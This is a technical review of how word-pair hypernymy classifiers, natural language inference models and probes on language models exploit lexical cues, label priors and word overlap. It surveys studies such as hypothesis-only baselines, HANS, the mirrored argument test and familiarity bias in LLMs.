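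On LEDS, compression raised average precision from 0.70 to 0.84, but two measures of whether the contexts of x are included in those of y did better, at 0.87 and 0.89. The advantage of patterns on BLESS therefore doesn't carry over to every test that requires a comparison. Gaps in the counts may partly explain this, since a true pair that the patterns miss looks much like a false one.

*Relational Word Embeddings* collects the words that appear between two related words in sentences and averages their vectors. It then learns a new vector for each word, so that the sum and the products of two words' new vectors predict this average. A classifier can use the new vectors for any pair of words in the vocabulary, including pairs that never occur in the same sentence, although the vectors were trained only on pairs that occurred together at least 25 times.

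*Relational Word Embeddings* reports rank correlations on part of HyperLex's lexical split. The difference between the two words' ordinary vectors gave 0.301 alone and 0.384 with the paper's new vectors, which draw on the text between the words. Adding the sum and products of the ordinary vectors instead gave 0.358, so most of the gain came from how the classifier combined the words rather than from the text between them.

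### Tests on switched pairs

The table shows whether each remedy has been tested on switched pairs and whether its training data contained any. "LEDS only" means that the only switched pairs were the shuffled ones in LEDS.

| Remedy | Switched pairs in training | Switched pairs in test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained random forest | yes | yes | accepts at most 18% |
| Reversed and switched negatives | yes | no | far fewer random pairs accepted as parts |
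| Products of the vectors | yes, in ROOT09 | yes, in ROOT09 | linear F1 up 12 to 19 points |
| Undersampling | LEDS only | LEDS only | better on new category words |
| Similarity kernel | LEDS only | yes, for all five datasets | accepts about half at a recall of 0.8 |
| Roller and Erk's method | LEDS only | LEDS only | F1 of 0.90 on LEDS |
| Paths between the words | yes, in ROOT09 | yes, in ROOT09 | hypernym F1 of 0.66 |
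| Compressed pattern counts | no training labels | LEDS only | average precision of 0.84 on LEDS |

Neither the directional similarity network nor the relational embeddings had a separate test on switched pairs. The similarity kernel is the only supervised remedy that researchers trained mostly without switched pairs and then tested on them, and it still accepted about half. The random forest did much better, but its training data included switched pairs of the same kind, made from the same words. The lexical split of ROOT09 is harder because the test words do not appear in training, but the products still raised a linear classifier's F1 on it from 66.0 to 77.9.

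But the switched pairs in ROOT09 were switched at random, in both the training and test data. Random switching mostly joins words from different topics, as in (apple, animal), so a classifier can reject most of these pairs by checking whether the words are related. It may still accept (apple, vegetable), where the wrong category is close to the right one. Gupta and colleagues found that such pairs are harder to classify in data that pairs names with categories, but they trained a separate classifier for each kind of false pair. None of these studies trained a hypernymy classifier on randomly switched pairs and then tested it on switched pairs with a closely related category.

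## Do sentence-pair classifiers and current language models fail in the same way?

Natural language inference is the sentence version of the word-pair task. A classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors". Most datasets use three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The hypothesis takes the place of y, the second word, so researchers can hide the premise to test whether a classifier needs it.

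### Hiding the premise

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. For MultiNLI, a later dataset, workers did the same with premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples and about 53% of the MultiNLI examples, compared with 34.3% and 35% for always choosing the most common label.

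The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a sentence that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", so general words became signs of entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this by using the sentence about animals outdoors as an example. To write a contradiction, workers often added a negation or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

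Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word w in the hypothesis indicates a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

This is the label prior of a word applied to sentences instead of word pairs, with three labels instead of two. In SNLI, they found "instrument" in 20 hypotheses, 90% of them labelled entailment, and "Nobody" in 52, all labelled contradiction.

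They then trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table shows its accuracy on the test data, or on the development data for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | written by crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | templates about people and things in a sentence | 86.6 | 65.4 |
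| SciTail | science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | generated automatically | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | premises with a word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| SICK | rewritten sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Add-one | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its relative gains were largest on the two that crowd workers wrote, with about twice the baseline accuracy on SNLI and more than one and a half times on MultiNLI. But a high score doesn't always come from quirks in the data, because anyone can judge some hypotheses without a premise, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" in SPR. On FN+, however, replacing words automatically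 often produced ungrammatical sentences, and the network seems to have detected them. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

A low score with the premise hidden also doesn't prove that a dataset requires comparing the two sentences. A DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, so hiding the premise removes very little information. Even so, neither the network nor the best system that saw both sentences did better than guessing, because the task was too hard for the systems of the time.

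### Did the full classifiers ignore the premise?

A classifier that sees both sentences could still exploit cues in the hypothesis. To test how much such classifiers rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three classifiers that see both sentences. The best was right on 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

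They concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But the classifiers also used the premise. One that followed the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong, but they got only 27% wrong. Other cues in the hypothesis can't explain much of the difference, because the neural network that Poliak and colleagues trained on SNLI hypotheses alone was only two points more accurate than the simple classifier. The word-pair classifiers of Levy and colleagues did much worse on the comparable test, accepting about three-quarters of switched pairs at a recall of 0.8.

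*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) leaves the training data unchanged and removes the premise only at test time. The accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MultiNLI fell to between 35% and 36%, about the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older recurrent network reached 45%. The paper treats this as evidence that the three transformers don't exploit cues in the hypothesis. But inputs without a premise are unlike anything in their training data, and a model that gave the same answer to all of them would also score about 35%. Such a model might still use the cues when a premise is present.

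Removing the easy examples from a dataset doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove all contradictions containing "no", the word will mostly occur in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Removing easy examples also discards real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead, as switched pairs do for category words.

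Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the cues that give away the label either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained classifiers on SNLI hypotheses and tested them on hypotheses written by GPT-4. A BERT classifier reached 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's, so GPT-4's writing contained many of the same cues in a stronger form. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models to study and reduce such biases, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

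### A test that cancels out the cues

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task whose cues can be balanced exactly. Each example has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. The classifier must choose the warrant that supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

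BERT was trained 20 times with different random seeds, and its best run reached 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. Parts of the argument were then hidden.

| What BERT received | Highest accuracy (%) | Median accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 |

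A classifier that sees only the warrants isn't shown what they are supposed to support, yet it came within six points of the best result. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples. Choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. In the test data alone, that choice was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

For the final test, Niven and Kao added a copy of every example with the opposite claim, which makes the other warrant the right one. For example, when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A classifier that uses only the warrants chooses the same one both times and is right once, so its accuracy must be 50%. BERT was also given the claim and the reason, but its best run reached only 53%.

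Some classifiers couldn't have done better, for the same reason that additive word-pair classifiers can't. Niven and Kao's general formula gives each warrant a score that is a weighted sum over the claim c, the reason r and the warrant w. If each part has its own fixed vector, the claim and the reason add the same amount to both scores and cancel out:

score(c, r, w₁) − score(c, r, w₂) = θ · w₁ − θ · w₂

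The simplest classifier, which uses word vectors, averaged 56.4% accuracy with the whole argument and 56.7% with only the warrants. BERT isn't limited in this way, because it reads the claim, the reason and a warrant together.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test supports this for BERT trained on the original 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show what BERT could learn from more or better data. When they also trained BERT on mirrored examples, its accuracy rose above chance. They attribute the improvement to cues in combinations of claims and warrants, which testing on only one part of the input would not detect.

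### A shortcut that uses both sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a shortcut that requires comparing the two sentences. The rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It correctly accepts "The judge was paid by the actor" as implying "The actor paid the judge". It also wrongly accepts "The actor was paid by the judge" as implying the same sentence.

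Training on MultiNLI favors this rule, which is right for 89% of the training pairs with complete overlap (2,158 of 2,419). In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those with a second simple rule, and the overlap rule is right for 94% of the remaining pairs.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples from each. The overlap rule gives the right answer for only half of the templates. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI accepted nearly all the true pairs, but their accuracy on the false pairs was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, which had an accuracy of 84% on MultiNLI, got 0% on pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

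People don't make the same errors. Crowd workers were right on 76% of a sample and three linguists on 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on true and false pairs, so the overlap rule is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

A hypothesis-only test can't detect the overlap shortcut, because overlap depends on both sentences. The closest counterpart for word pairs is accepting (wheel, vehicle) because the words are related and "vehicle" is a category word. Even a classifier with an interaction term can compare the two inputs in the wrong way.

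Retraining helped, as it did for word pairs. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same. Another classifier still failed on the templates in which only word order matters, because it ignores word order. Its accuracy on MultiNLI also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

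They also left some templates out of the added training data to see whether BERT had learned a general rule. BERT handled some of the missing templates well, but it got 0% on true pairs with a passive premise. The added data still contained many false pairs with passive premises, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut from it, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

Word overlap also affects newer models, at least in their internal vectors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each example has a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the sentence's words but means something else. A model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures became less common in later layers but never disappeared.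 Models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

However, distances between vectors may understate what a model can distinguish. Diera and Scherp found that synonyms and antonyms had almost the same cosine similarity in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, but a linear classifier trained on one layer of the same model recognized 98% of antonym pairs.

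### Judging a conclusion by whether it is familiar

A language model can answer inference questions without training on a dataset like SNLI, so it needn't learn that dataset's label priors. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that such models can neglect the premise for a different reason. They showed LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B four worked examples each, then tested them on pairs of short statements about the same people, places or things.

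In their main test, which resembles a switched pair, they kept the hypothesis and the names but replaced the rest of the premise at random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, to estimate whether the model had learned the hypothesis from its training text.

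With a random premise, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" 41.3% of the time if the hypothesis was familiar and 18.8% if it wasn't. LLaMA and PaLM gave that answer 1.9 and 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis was familiar. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did imply the hypothesis, so some of these answers were right. Those cases could explain GPT-3.5's gap of more than 22 points only if they were heavily concentrated among the familiar hypotheses. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

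Changing the names also had a large effect, although the inference doesn't depend on them. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for any other country and food. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the true pairs with their original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names to retrieve memorized statements.

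They then split the original pairs by whether familiarity pointed to the right answer. The scores below summarize precision and recall over all thresholds, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 100.

| Model | Familiarity points to the right answer | Familiarity points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

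The effect varied between datasets. On a second dataset with more complex sentences, GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5, but PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

The models also answered "entailment" more often when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. The rule often works, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements imply general ones. Like the diff classifiers, it compares positions on a single scale:

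score(premise, hypothesis) = log frequency(hypothesis) − log frequency(premise)

The score is additive, so it can't measure whether the two statements are related. With random premises, and with names replaced by placeholders such as "location X", the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when this rule favoured it.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the familiarity bias with the hypothesis-only effect. Both lead a model to neglect the premise, but the familiarity bias comes from pretraining and the hypothesis-only effect from a labelled dataset. Rebalancing the dataset therefore can't remove familiarity bias from a model that never trained on it. To counter the bias, the paper has the model answer several altered versions of a question and combines the results.

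Familiarity might even help with hypernymy. A model that accepts only familiar statements would tend to accept "a dog is an animal" and reject the switched pair, "a rifle is an animal". The inference test is difficult because it pairs a true statement with a premise that doesn't support it, whereas a switched word pair is false in itself. Poor results on random premises therefore aren't evidence that a model would accept switched word pairs.

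McKenna and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4, and its score also dropped substantially when familiarity pointed to the wrong answer. All four models are now several generations old, so the size of their bias is a poor guide to current models.

### Probes need the same controls

Researchers often test whether a language model represents hypernymy by training a probe, a small classifier that receives the model's internal activations. The probe assigns a relation to a pair of words, so it is itself a word-pair classifier. It can learn label priors or detect category words even if the language model contains no information about how the two words are related.

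An early study of BERT by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues illustrates the risk. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), the study's probe was over 90% accurate when its training data included the first word of each test pair but not the hypernym, and less than 60% accurate, close to guessing, when the data included neither word. The probe lost most of its apparent knowledge of hypernymy when it could no longer use what it had learned about one familiar word.

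Unlike the inputs to older classifiers, a language model's activations can already reflect a comparison of the two words, because the model processes them together when a prompt contains both. A linear probe on those activations may therefore detect the relation without an interaction term of its own, and the four-pair proof doesn't apply to the model and probe together. But the probe may also succeed by detecting that "animal" is a general word, and its score alone doesn't show which it detected.

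Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **One word:** The researcher trains a second probe on prompts that contain only y. Using the activations for y from the full prompt wouldn't be enough, because they may already contain information about x.
- **Switched pairs:** The researcher measures the original probe's match error on pairs such as (dog, vehicle).

Hessel and Lee's additive approximation is a third option. It would require running the language model and the probe on every combination of first and second words, but no retraining.

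### Reversed pairs in three language models

Diera and Scherp drew 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the model's activations over each sentence to get the input for their linear probes.

To test direction, they swapped the words in hypernym, hyponym and random pairs. A hypernym pair then becomes a hyponym pair and vice versa, while a random pair stays random. The table shows the probes' accuracy before and after the swap, using the best-performing layer in each case.

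| Model | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. However, their paper defines the labels inconsistently, giving (dog, animal) as the example of hypernymy when describing the data but (animal, dog) when describing the reversal test. The models handled the swap better for one direction than for the other, but it is unclear which. The two sets of pairs also had no overlap, so they may have differed in how general their words were, which could explain some of the difference.

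Diera and Scherp also changed the activations directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and selected the features that most influenced the probe. When the probe classified pairs into one of the four relations, adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs in Llama 3.1 raised the share labeled as hypernyms by 69 percentage points. Removing the features changed a correct hypernymy label to a different one for 35% of the pairs. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

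These experiments show which features cause the probe's answer, but not what those features represent. If the probe detects category words, its most influential features will be those for category words, and adding them will still make it answer "hypernymy". Diera and Scherp draw causal conclusions only about the probe, not about the language model's output.

### Words and contexts

Cao and colleagues took the two words from different sentences, so the language model never processed them together. Any comparison therefore had to happen in the probe, and they chose one with an interaction term:

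score(x, y) = xᵀWy

The vectors x and y come from the model's last layer, and the probe learns a separate table of weights, W, for each relation. This is the same kind of term that a quadratic kernel adds to a word-pair classifier. The probe chose among six relations and "unrelated", and its test words did not occur in training.

They also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. For hypernyms in Llama 3.1, the F1 was 0.49 with the real vectors and 0.24 with random ones, a difference of 0.25. The difference was 0.12 for FastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

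In this control, Cao and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the control probe could learn how common each relation was but nothing about particular words or types of word. A category-word detector works only with real vectors, so subtracting the control probe's score doesn't remove the detector's contribution.

The probe's results on indirect hypernyms offer some evidence that it doesn't rely only on how general y is. Cao and colleagues trained it only on direct pairs, such as (gym, building), and tested it on pairs several steps apart in WordNet, such as (gym, object). If only the generality of y mattered, the probe should do at least as well on the distant pairs. Instead, scores fell as the distance grew, and Llama 3.1 did worse than the random-vector control at nine steps. Scores may have fallen because the words in distant pairs are less similar, which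 would mean the probe compares them to some extent. But very general words may also have been rare as hypernyms in the direct pairs, so the result isn't conclusive.

The direction of a relation was also hard to recognize. With Llama 3.1, the probe labelled only 25% of hypernym pairs correctly in both orders. Diera and Scherp's much higher figures aren't directly comparable, because their probes had fewer relations to choose from and the model saw both words in the same sentence.

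Cao and colleagues then measured how much the results depended on the word itself and how much on its context. To remove the word, they hid it from the model and used a vector based on the surrounding text. To remove the context, they changed the attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others, so that each word drew either on none of the others or on all of them equally. The table shows the average drop in controlled F1 for hypernymy.

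| Model | Controlled F1 | Loss without the word | Loss without the correct context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The word mattered more for Llama 3.1, and the context mattered more for ModernBERT and LLaDA. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's figures and abstract agree with the table. Part of the difference may come from the method. Hiding the word left Llama 3.1 with less information, because it could use only the text before the word, while ModernBERT and LLaDA could use the text on both sides.

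A strong dependence on the word isn't the same as lexical memorization. Any method of recognizing hypernyms needs information about which words it is comparing, and the test words were new to the probe. The experiment removed information from both words at once, so it can't show whether the probe relied mainly on y.

### Which controls did the two studies use?

| Control | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
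|---|---|---|
| New words in the test | yes | yes |
| Reversed pairs | yes | yes |
| Probe trained on random vectors | no | yes |
| Probe trained on one word | no | no |
| Separate test on switched pairs | no | no |

Cao and colleagues drew their unrelated pairs from the same collection of nouns as their related pairs, so some of the unrelated pairs probably resemble switched pairs. But they report a single score for all unrelated pairs, so a high error rate on those ending in a category word could go unnoticed.

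Both studies also measure what a probe can extract from a model, which may differ from what the model uses when it answers a question. Cao and colleagues make this point and add that large commercial models may overcome some of the limits they found. A more direct test of such models would be to ask whether a rifle is an animal and whether a salmon is an appliance, then compare the share of "yes" answers with the share for true pairs. Adding closer cases such as (apple, vegetable) would test whether the model does more than notice that two words are unrelated.
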